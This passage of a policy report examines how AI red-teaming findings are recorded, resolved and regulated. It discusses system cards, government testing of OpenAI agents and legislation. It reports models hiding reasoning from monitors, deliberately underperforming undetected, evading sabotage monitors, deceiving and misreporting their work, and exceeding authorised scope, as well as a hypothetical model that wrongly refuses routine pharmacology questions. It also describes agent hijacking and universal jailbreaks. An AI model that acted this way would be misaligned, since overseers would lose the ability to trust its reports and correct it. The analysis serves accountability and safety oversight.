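In October 2025 Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria, apparently by treating alternatives (such as human and AI grading) as one. Sixteen were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those were met fully. No report met the other seven, which included giving sample questions, describing elicitation in full and stating what would have disproved the conclusion.

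The best-reported individual tests fell well short of that combined total. Anthropic at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria for its best-reported test, and Google DeepMind met 5 of the 19 that applied to its own. OpenAI's reporting varied even within a single document, meeting 11 of 20 criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

Some omissions would have been easy to fix. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. The expert scores were already published, although for one test the experts had taken a harder version than the model. Google DeepMind did give confidence intervals for its virology results, which the other two companies left out, so each company could have improved its report by adopting practices from the others.

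These scores describe the most open companies in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so they are a poor guide to the system cards of 2026. Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed and recommended repeating the comparison for later models. The Future of Life Institute's comparison from November 2025 covers eight developers, but it describes their tests and doesn't score the reports against STREAM.

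*Evaluation Cards* measures gaps in reporting on a much larger scale. It draws on about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, most of which have nothing to do with dangerous abilities. *Evaluation Cards* reports four main gaps:

- In 96.5% of cases (a case being one model's result on one measure of one benchmark), at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Such settings include the prompt template and how much randomness the model's answers had.
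- Where a developer and an outside party had both reported the same test, the developers filled in none of these settings. The outsiders filled in 16.6%, which is still very little.
- The typical benchmark's documentation covered 10.7% of the items in the project's own scheme.
- Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of groups.

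The 10.7% is partly due to how demanding the scheme is, and software that collects information from published sources may miss details that a developer put elsewhere. The last gap is the most relevant to red teaming. Hardly any results get a second check, yet when two organisations check the same thing, they disagree about half the time. The pairs that several organisations chose to test may not be typical, so the rate of disagreement could be different for the other 98.2%. Even so, a precise-looking result from a single tester is less certain than it appears, particularly if nobody else knows the settings.

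### Four findings about Model M

The entries below apply these rules to four of Model M's 12 findings:

| | Dangerous tasks | Jailbreaks | Cyberattacks | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | Government institute | Independent evaluator | Independent evaluator | Independent evaluator |
| Version | M-1, filters off | M-2, filters on | M-2, filters on | M-2, filters on |
| Successes | 16 of 40 tasks | 20 of 200 requests, one attempt each | 0 of 600 attempts, using 20 techniques | Test not run |
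| 95% range | 26% to 55% | 7% to 15% | Up to 0.5%, or 14% if all wordings of a technique succeed or fail together | None |
| Severity | High | Evaluator: high. Developer: low | High if an attack succeeded | Unknown |
| Repeated? | Yes, by a second specialist | Yes, 17 of the 20 worked again | No | No |
| Previous model | 11 of 40 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Tester's conclusion | M-1 can help plan a dangerous experiment | The safeguards are unreliable | No help found, but the filters may have hidden the ability | No conclusion, because the developer withheld the model's reasoning |

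Model M's predecessor completed 11 of the same 40 tasks, and a rise from 11 to 16 could easily be due to chance. The institute can report that M-1 is dangerous in this respect, but it would need more tasks to show that the model is more dangerous than its predecessor.

The developer rated the jailbreaks as low severity because it believed a user could find the same information in a textbook. The evaluator disagreed, because the model had also corrected mistakes in the user's plan, which a textbook can't do. Both ratings and the reasons for them belong in the entry, since the people deciding on the release may find the evaluator's reasoning more convincing.

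## How findings are resolved before release

When a finding reaches the developer, someone has to decide whether to fix the problem, accept it or change the release. Majumdar and colleagues point out that organisations don't need to address every risk their red teams identify. A record can therefore be good even if it contains unfixed findings, provided readers can tell which problems the developer fixed and which it chose to leave.

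### Six possible outcomes

"Addressed" and "mitigated" could describe almost anything a developer does after receiving a finding. The outcomes below are more exact:

| Outcome | Meaning | Who decides | Evidence needed | Dates and owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and retested | The developer made a change, and the original attack and variants of it then failed on the version due for release | The original tester, or a team that didn't build the fix | Attempts and successes before and after the change | Dates of the fix and the retest; the engineer who made the fix |
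| Changed but not retested | The developer made a change, but nobody has repeated the test since | The team that made the change | What changed, and why there was no retest | Date of the change and deadline for the retest; the person arranging it |
| Reduced by another safeguard | The weakness remains, but a different protection makes it harder to exploit or limits the harm | The head of safeguards | A test of that protection against this attack | Date of that test; the team running the protection |
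| Accepted with reasons | The developer understands the weakness and releases the model anyway | A senior person accountable for the release | The severity, the reasons and any objection from the tester | Dates of the decision and the next review; the person who accepted the risk |
| Open at release | Nobody has settled on a response, or a test is unfinished | The people approving the release, who must know that it's open | What is known, what is missing and any temporary protection | Date of the finding and target date for an answer; the investigator |
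| Release restricted or cancelled | The developer limits who can use the model or what it will do, or doesn't release it | The company's leadership | The findings behind the decision, and the conditions for reversing it | Date of the decision; the person who can reverse it |

A restriction or cancellation applies to the whole model, so each finding that led to it still needs one of the other five outcomes. If a developer cancels a release because the model deceives users, the model is still deceptive, so the finding stays open until someone deals with the cause.

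Someone with the power to refuse must decide whether to accept a finding. An open finding shouldn't become accepted just because the release date has arrived. If it is still open after release, its owner has to keep working on it, and outside evaluators based at the company could later check the result.

### What a retest has to show

A retest repeats the original test, and variants of it, after a fix. One failed attempt is rarely enough to show that the fix worked. If an attack works half the time and the fix does nothing, the next attempt still has an even chance of failing. Five failed attempts in a row would happen only about 3% of the time without a real change, so they are good evidence that the fix did something. But they are compatible with a remaining success rate of up to 45%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen below 5%, a tester needs 59 failed attempts in a row.

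Testing variants of reported prompts matters because a developer can train a model to refuse the exact prompts without removing the underlying weakness. For one set of jailbreak tests on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attack program it had not used to generate training data. That is a sensible precaution, and a tester can achieve the same thing by writing new variants by hand.

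When retesting, testers also have to check whether the fix caused new problems, usually refusals of harmless requests. In OpenAI's biology tests, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most serious requests, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests it did not refuse fell from 98.9% to 97.8%. People need both pairs of numbers to judge this tradeoff, which most would accept.

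Finally, later training can undo an earlier fix. Developers can check for this with regression testing, which means running old attacks again on the new version. OpenAI did this with Astra and found "no material regressions" on the earlier jailbreaks it tried. It also found further jailbreaks when it searched for new techniques, as described earlier, and writes that it continues to test the mitigations it introduced. It doesn't make clear whether those mitigations had passed a retest by launch or belonged under "changed but not retested".

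### OpenAI's work with CAISI and AISI in 2025

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (12 September 2025) is the fullest public account of government testers and a developer working through findings together. It covers two separate projects.

CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and operate a computer for its user. Early access helped the team understand how the system was built before they attacked the released product. In July, the team found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to take over the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into.

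CAISI initially thought the flaws were harmless because other protections blocked their use. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which hostile text that an agent reads diverts it from its task. The combined attack worked about half the time. If CAISI had stopped at its first assessment, it would have logged the flaws as two low-severity software bugs.

OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report. That is very fast, but OpenAI mentions no retest. Because the attack succeeded only half the time, a single failed attempt after the fix would have proved little. Users also already had the product when CAISI reported the flaws, so the episode is evidence of a quick response after release, not of a flaw caught before it.

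AISI's project was longer and had a different target. From May 2025 it looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests without needing a new design for each, in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it:

- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public;
- helpful-only versions of the models;
- the internal policy on biological misuse;
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations;
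- the option of having some protections switched off, so that it could test others separately.

OpenAI also disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts, and built special test configurations in response to AISI's findings. The two teams met roughly once a week until the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack again.

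AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some covered universal jailbreaks against the monitoring, which AISI had found by hand and with automated attacks. Others covered gaps in the product's configuration that let harmful material enter or leave unchecked. OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, changes to how it enforced its policies, and further training of its classifiers.

The repeated rounds in effect retested the safeguards as a whole. OpenAI also measured its improved monitoring against the jailbreaks AISI had found, which is close to retesting those findings. It describes improvements for the configuration flaws but doesn't describe retesting them. It also doesn't say how many of the dozen or more reports ended in each outcome, or which fixes were in place before ChatGPT Agent launched.

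Some weaknesses remained. OpenAI reports AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger, and that by the end, developing a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI infers that an attacker would probably be noticed and banned before finishing. In the terms used above, OpenAI had reduced the weakness through another safeguard. But AISI worked with the bans switched off, so the project measured only the flags. An attacker who spread the work over many accounts might last longer than OpenAI expects.

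The institutes have confirmed only the outline of this work. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic provided in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of safeguards, and refers readers to the companies' posts. *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), from NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, confirms that CAISI worked to identify security issues in the companies' systems. It also refers readers to the companies for the improvements that followed.

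OpenAI is therefore the only source for the 50% success rate, the one-day fix, the number of reports and AISI's favourable view. Later summaries by the news site CyberScoop and the law firm Burges Salmon draw on the same posts, so they don't independently confirm the account. Neither institute disputed it in its own statement, and both endorsed its publication, which makes outright invention unlikely. However, neither institute said whether the fixes had held, though either could easily have done so.

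### GPT-6 Astra: released with restrictions

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had "critical" cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it released the model two days later. According to Fortune (2026), no model that OpenAI planned to release had reached that level before.

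OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model at the Critical level as one that can discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release until it believed its strengthened safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It planned to open advanced cybersecurity work at first only to a small group of testers, and later to other defenders through a vetted programme called Daybreak Blue.

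The system card reports that Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a working demonstration of an exploit with its default safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. The ability is still in the model, so the public's protection depends on both the safeguards and OpenAI's control over who gets past them. A stolen or fraudulently obtained Daybreak account would defeat that control, which is presumably why OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security.

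OpenAI also released Astra with a known weakness that the restriction did not address. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got past the internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives reasons for releasing it anyway: the evidence of this weakness came largely from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol in other tests.

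This finding is best classified as "accepted with reasons", although OpenAI doesn't use the term and is still investigating. The reasons are reasonable, but they depend on alignment tests, and a model that can hide misbehaviour from monitors may also be able to hide it during those tests. An entry for this finding would need a review date and a description of the result that would make OpenAI reconsider. AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks should have a separate entry next to it, with their own outcome.

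### GPT-6.1 Astra: cancelled

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Accounts of the decision trace back to a Wall Street Journal report. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reported its work to users.

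Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* also describes progress on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. This improvement and the failure may be connected, since a model that persists through obstacles can also exceed the limits of its instructions. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the decline and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

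Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations and that the Wall Street Journal did not name the evaluations. The public explanation also omits the scores and pass marks. Without these details, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 failed narrowly or by a wide margin, or whether OpenAI had set the pass marks before it saw the results.

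Those details became more important on 17 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) explains why the company had held back GPT-6.1 but gives no results for the new model on the tests GPT-6.1 failed. GPT-6.2's record should include results from the same two evaluations, run in the same way on all three versions of Astra. If OpenAI changed the tests in the intervening 50 days, it should run the old ones too.

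Both cases suggest what the record of a release decision should contain:

- the exact version, and the options that the company considered, including delay;
- the findings that mattered most, with scores and the pass marks set beforehand;
- who made the recommendation, who took the decision and whether anyone objected;
- for a restricted release, who gets access, how the developer checks them, and what results would widen or end that access;
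- for a cancelled release, whether staff still use the model internally, and which tests a successor must pass.

*Path to Astra* does not name a decision-maker or set a test result as the condition for wider access. The system card attributes the decision to the company's leadership without identifying anyone. A public version of the record could give job titles and leave personal names in the internal version.

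### What software security does with a flaw

Software companies have long received reports of flaws from uninvited outsiders. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately, the company gets time to repair it, and then one or both publish the details. There is usually a deadline, which keeps the company from delaying action on the report indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days before it publishes, whether or not a repair exists.

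Many companies also offer safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith and follow the published rules. For an AI model, the promise would have to cover account bans too. AISI could develop its jailbreaks without interruption because OpenAI had switched the bans off. According to OpenAI, an uninvited researcher who triggered as many flags would probably lose access.

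AI developers have adopted parts of this system. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI broadly welcomed new OpenAI and Anthropic schemes that reward people for reporting ways to bypass safeguards. But Sinha and colleagues list responsible disclosure among the things AI red teaming lacks.

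Some findings go through the ordinary process for disclosing software flaws. While OpenAI was testing Astra's hacking skills, the model discovered and used two previously unknown flaws in other people's software. OpenAI said it was disclosing them to the maintainers. A red-teaming log needs a separate place for findings like these, because the model's developer can't fix them and deciding whether to release the model doesn't resolve them.

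### Where the comparison fails

Programmers can often fix a software flaw with a small code change, but many of the best-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues cite images altered to fool a classifier, a problem researchers have studied for over a decade with little progress. OpenAI concedes in the Astra card that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

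CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent combined both kinds of weakness: two software flaws, which a company can repair in a day, and hijacking, which exploited how the agent handles hostile text. Repairing the flaws would break that attack, but an attacker could later pair hijacking with another flaw. A log should therefore list the hijacking separately and not mark it resolved because the software flaws were "fixed within one business day".

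Software security also has a few weaknesses with no general fix. Sinha and colleagues cite Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors. The industry patches known attacks, makes new ones harder to carry out and adds other layers of protection. Sinha and colleagues recommend treating unpatchable AI weaknesses in the same way, with one entry for the class and a separate one for each attack in it. A developer could then close the entry for a jailbreak while leaving the class open. This would also distinguish a narrow repair from a deeper one. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both organizations tested successive versions of its jailbreak filters before deployment, and Burges Salmon's summary mentions changes to the filters' architecture as well as targeted improvements.

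The same weakness can also appear in other companies' models. In February 2026 AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Someone who discovers such a technique has to warn several developers, and one developer's early fix doesn't protect its competitors' users. Developers of open-weight models also can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

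A fixed 90-day deadline suits these problems badly because, if no complete repair exists, publishing the method on day 90 may only help attackers. Sinha and colleagues suggest longer timelines and coordination among more parties. But longer timelines could become indefinite delays, which deadlines were meant to prevent. A reasonable compromise would be a deadline for choosing one of the outcomes in the table and telling the finder, even when a full repair is impossible. Developers would also need a shared severity scale, or one company could treat a jailbreak as urgent while another treats it as trivial. OpenAI says it is working on a common rating system with industry partners.

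Sinha and colleagues argue against separate disclosure centres for AI flaws because attackers use whichever weakness is easiest to exploit, whatever its kind. Other researchers want separate centres because they think the disclosure model used for software would impose the wrong structure on a young field. CAISI's combined attack supports Sinha and colleagues, since two separate centres might each have received a report of only half the attack and rated it harmless.

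### Model M's 12 findings

Model M's developer has dealt with its 12 findings as follows:

| Outcome | Number | Findings | "Addressed"? | "Verified"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and retested | 7 | Seven problems of low or moderate severity | Yes | Yes |
| Changed but not retested | 2 | Help with dangerous tasks; the jailbreaks | Yes | No |
| Accepted with reasons | 1 | Wrongly refuses some routine pharmacology questions | No | No |
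| Open at release | 2 | Possible sandbagging; ability in cyberattacks without filters | No | No |

The developer made changes for 9 of the 12 findings, but nobody retested two of those changes. It could truthfully report that it had addressed 9 findings, though a stricter report would count only the 7 it had verified.

The developer could also count the accepted finding and report "10 of 12 closed", since it decided to tolerate the wrongful refusals rather than loosen the filter and risk letting dangerous questions through. It could instead leave out the two open findings, arguing that nobody has shown either to be a flaw, and report "9 of 10 addressed". That figure is the most flattering, but it excludes the questions the developer never answered.

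None of the totals accounts for severity. The two unverified changes concern the findings that testers rated high severity. The developer responded to both by retraining the model shortly before release, when the institute and the evaluator no longer had access. All seven verified fixes concern less severe problems. The retraining could have undone these fixes, and they count as verified only because the developer reran those seven tests afterward.

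The developer could improve on this with little effort, because it already has the transcripts of the evaluator's 200 jailbreak attempts. It could invite the evaluator back to repeat the test with some new wordings. If the attacks failed, the verified count would rise to 8 of 12 and include one of the two findings that a tester had rated high severity. If they still worked, the developer would find out before its users did.

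## What laws and voluntary codes require

Few rules tell Model M's developer how to count its 12 findings or which of them to publish. What it owes depends on where it offers the model, how much revenue it has and what it has promised. The instruments also differ in force:

- The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 are laws, though RAISE takes effect only on 1 January 2027 and the Illinois audits start a year after that.
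- The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.
- The federal FRONTIER Act is a bill.
- The White House accord of September 2026 and companies' own safety frameworks are promises.

California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which both began as bills in 2025, mainly concern the organisations that check developers.

### The EU's AI Act and its code

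The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Its strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must conduct and document adversarial testing. They must also describe any internal or external red teaming in detail in their technical documentation, which the EU's AI Office can ask to see.

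The EU AI Act already requires developers to keep a written record of red teaming. But they can meet this duty using only their own staff, and the Act doesn't make the documentation public. The duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to impose fines a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The code of practice gives detail that the Act lacks. A company that doesn't sign it, such as Meta, must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The code has no fines of its own, so a signatory that ignores it risks a penalty only if it has also broken the Act.

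Under the code, the main document is the model report, which goes to the AI Office. It covers much of what a good red-teaming record needs:

- how the developer ran and scored its evaluations, and how it tried to draw out the model's full abilities;
- random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the access and other resources that internal teams and external evaluators received;
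- any available reports by external evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows;
- why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable, and whether outside input informed the decision to go ahead.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. A developer can take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim report at launch. The AI Office may therefore receive the full report after users have the model, which limits the report's value as a check on the release decision.

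The code is stricter than the Act on outside testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes it as requiring signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". There are two exceptions. A developer can go without external evaluators if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one whose risks the developer has already shown to be acceptable. It can also do so if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. In both cases, it must justify the exception in the model report.

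These exceptions are reasonable because an outsider with the report can check whether they applied. Model M's developer could not use the second one because it had found a qualified evaluator. The code also calls for evaluators to have adequate access and time, and gives 20 business days as an example for most tests. The developer's refusal to provide M-2 without filters raises the separate issue of whether its evaluator had both.

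The public gets much less information than the AI Office does. Signatories publish a summary of the model report only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards. The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards.

The Commission can also test models itself. A draft regulation from March 2026 would give its evaluators access to a model's weights, the infrastructure it runs on and anything the developer's employees can use. Outside testers have usually had much less access. Uuk welcomes these powers but notes that the draft sets no length for an evaluation and does not provide for publishing the results. He recommends publishing a summary with trade secrets removed.

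Uuk also finds the draft's independence rules weak. They cover an expert's contracts and other ties over the previous 12 months, and don't require the expert to declare conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who worked for a drug company in the previous three years, and the EU's food safety agency requires declarations that go back five years. Uuk would let experts come straight from AI companies until August 2028, because so few others have the skills, and tighten the rules after that. This order is sensible as long as the experts' declarations are public from the start.

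### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must each publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them.

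When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report summarizing its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious safety incidents and regular summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally.

"Catastrophic" here covers only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through, for example, biological weapons, large cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control. Model M's wrongful refusals of pharmacology questions and many ordinary jailbreaks would fall outside the law.

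For Model M, the developer could write that it had assessed biological and cyber risks, that the model could help plan some dangerous experiments, that safeguards reduced the danger, and that a government institute, an independent evaluator and contracted experts had taken part. This would probably be enough for the summary. Readers would learn nothing about the 594 hours, the two checkpoints, the access the developer refused or the two findings still open at release.

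SB 53 offers some protection against exaggeration because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the developer claimed to have verified its fix for the dangerous biology tasks, it could be violating the law, since nobody retested that fix. A vague phrase such as "extensively red-teamed" would be much harder to challenge.

The penalty can reach $1 million per violation. A violation can include breaking the company's own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cautions that it is legally unclear what would count as one. This gives companies an incentive to keep their commitments vague, because a promise of outside testing "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise of 20 days of it.

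New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further on testing by requiring developers to keep enough detail for a third party to replicate their tests, which would have covered most of the settings discussed earlier.

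Illinois went further than either state in requiring outside checks. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and from 1 January 2028 it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. Like SB 53, SB 315 requires a published framework that covers the use of third parties.

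*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes the act as saying that the audit covers the company's "compliance with the requirements of this Section". A company that followed the rules could therefore get a good report even if its model was dangerous. This would be more likely if its framework made weak promises about testing. The law also requires the developer to "retain" the auditor, which normally means choosing and paying it. Miles Brundage, who runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, has suggested a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". His institute still endorsed the Illinois bill, and even an audit limited to compliance would be better than a company's unchecked word.

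### California's measures on auditors

SB 813 and AB 1405 take a different approach. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, but it would give developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by their models. This could attract companies that would resist a mandate. They might also look for the most lenient certifier, so the scheme would depend on how strictly the state supervised the certifiers.

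Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, rules on their independence and a way to report misconduct. It appears to have passed, since Jefferson Public Radio describes Bauer-Kahan as the legislator behind two new laws on AI auditors. SB 813's status is less certain, and either bill may have changed since it was introduced. As introduced, neither would have required developers to have their models tested, although the register would help readers look up an auditor's history.

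### The federal bill and the White House accord

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) could replace much of the state legislation. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with other members of both parties on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) relays the sponsors' summary, which lists model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers.

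The bill would also create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess developers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that the assessors would examine a company's practices and how it responds to the risks it detects. Their assessments would therefore cover what happens after a red-teaming finding, which SB 53 barely addresses. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that didn't comply could face civil or criminal penalties.

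Licensing would also give developers less control over the choice of assessor. How much less would depend on how many organisations were licensed and whether a developer could choose freely among them.

The bill's effect on the states is more contentious. The bill came from a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan later split into 11 bills. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reports that the draft would override state laws on how developers build AI models for three years, unless Congress renewed the provision. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". If the override began before the federal audits, developers could temporarily have fewer duties than they do now.

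In mid-September the FRONTIER Act was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the pieces of the package could be recombined for a floor vote in December. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The White House accord has no legal force. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and press accounts list its main commitments as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke it would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, but no fine. The accord could still be useful if the auditors publish their findings, because outsiders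 could then compare the companies.

### What companies promise in their own frameworks

Most frontier developers have written a safety framework, a policy for identifying, measuring and responding to severe risks. Sixteen companies promised to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Twelve had published one by December 2025. Mistral, a French developer, was among those that had not.

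These frameworks used to be purely voluntary. They matter more now that SB 53 can penalise a company for breaking its own, and the EU code also requires one. The promises of outside testing are weak, though. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* collects the wording of three:

- Anthropic's policy has capability and alignment evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate".
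- OpenAI will work with third parties "when available and feasible".
- Google DeepMind includes external evaluations in its risk assessments "as appropriate".

Each company decides for itself what is appropriate or feasible. Model M's developer refused to give the evaluator an unfiltered checkpoint because the release date was too close. That refusal would not breach a promise to allow testing "when feasible", even though the developer had chosen the date. Companies need some flexibility, since a minor update may not justify a month of outside testing and a good evaluator may be busy. The EU code allows for both situations with defined exceptions and a duty to explain them, and companies could write their own promises the same way.

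*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scored all 12 frameworks in December 2025. Its 65 criteria were adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the criteria on identifying, analysing and treating risks, a second scored those on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

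All 12 companies scored between 0% and 10% on the criteria for open-ended red teaming, which is a search for kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed. A score of 10% means that the framework barely acknowledges the idea. Amazon and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and Nvidia wrote that it might test for "emerging risks", but no company described a process explicitly aimed at finding new categories of risk. None scored above 10% on using red-teaming results in its account of how harm might happen.

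The overall scores were low too, from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company could score 54% by combining the best commitment from each company's framework, but it would still score no more than 10% on open-ended red teaming.

The study graded only the commitments in companies' frameworks. Companies may do more open-ended red teaming than they commit to, and some have. Anthropic described such work in 2022, but the researchers gave no credit for it because they couldn't tell whether it had continued. Companies may also do less than they commit to. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third overall. That connection makes little difference to the red-teaming result, where all 12 companies were at the bottom of the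 scale.

Some of the frameworks have changed since the study, which scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic published version 3 in February 2026. Revisions can also weaken a framework. xAI's draft contained specific danger thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds in cyber evaluations. Such changes are hard to notice when a framework has no list of changes, so a red-teaming record should identify the version that applied when the company decided to release the model.

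The low scores mean that a company could stop looking for unknown risks without breaking a promise, and that a regulator enforcing the framework could not make it continue. They are not evidence that developers never look for these risks.

### AISI's statement on best practice

The UK has no equivalent law, so AISI is trying to influence developers through technical advice. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, follows the prime minister's commitment in September to work towards standards for developing the most capable systems securely and "with appropriate transparency".

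*AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes an AISI document as guidance on gaps that appear while companies train and evaluate models. In it, AISI argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices companies use to manage its risks, and that risks now appear earlier, during a model's development. AISI draws on its three years of testing models and on work with its American counterpart, and asks developers to help establish new technical practices and controls.

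The Hugging Face break-in is one such early risk. Companies that follow AISI's advice will need to start their records before the release candidate and include the versions that only employees used.

AISI states that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hopes agreed practice could later inform formal standards. Developers can ignore the advice without penalty, and those that already cooperate with AISI are probably the most likely to adopt it.

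### What each instrument covers

The table shows which of six parts of a red-teaming record each instrument covers. It includes information given to either a regulator or the public. "Required" under the EU code applies only to companies that sign it. A dash means that the published accounts cited above do not mention the item, though the full text may cover it.

| Instrument and status | Tester identity | Hours | Access | Findings | Unresolved issues | Independent checking |
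|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (law) | Partly required | Absent | Absent | Required | Partly required | Absent |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Partly required | Partly required | Required | Required | Partly required | Partly required |
| California SB 53 (law) | Partly required | Absent | Absent | Partly required | Absent | Absent |
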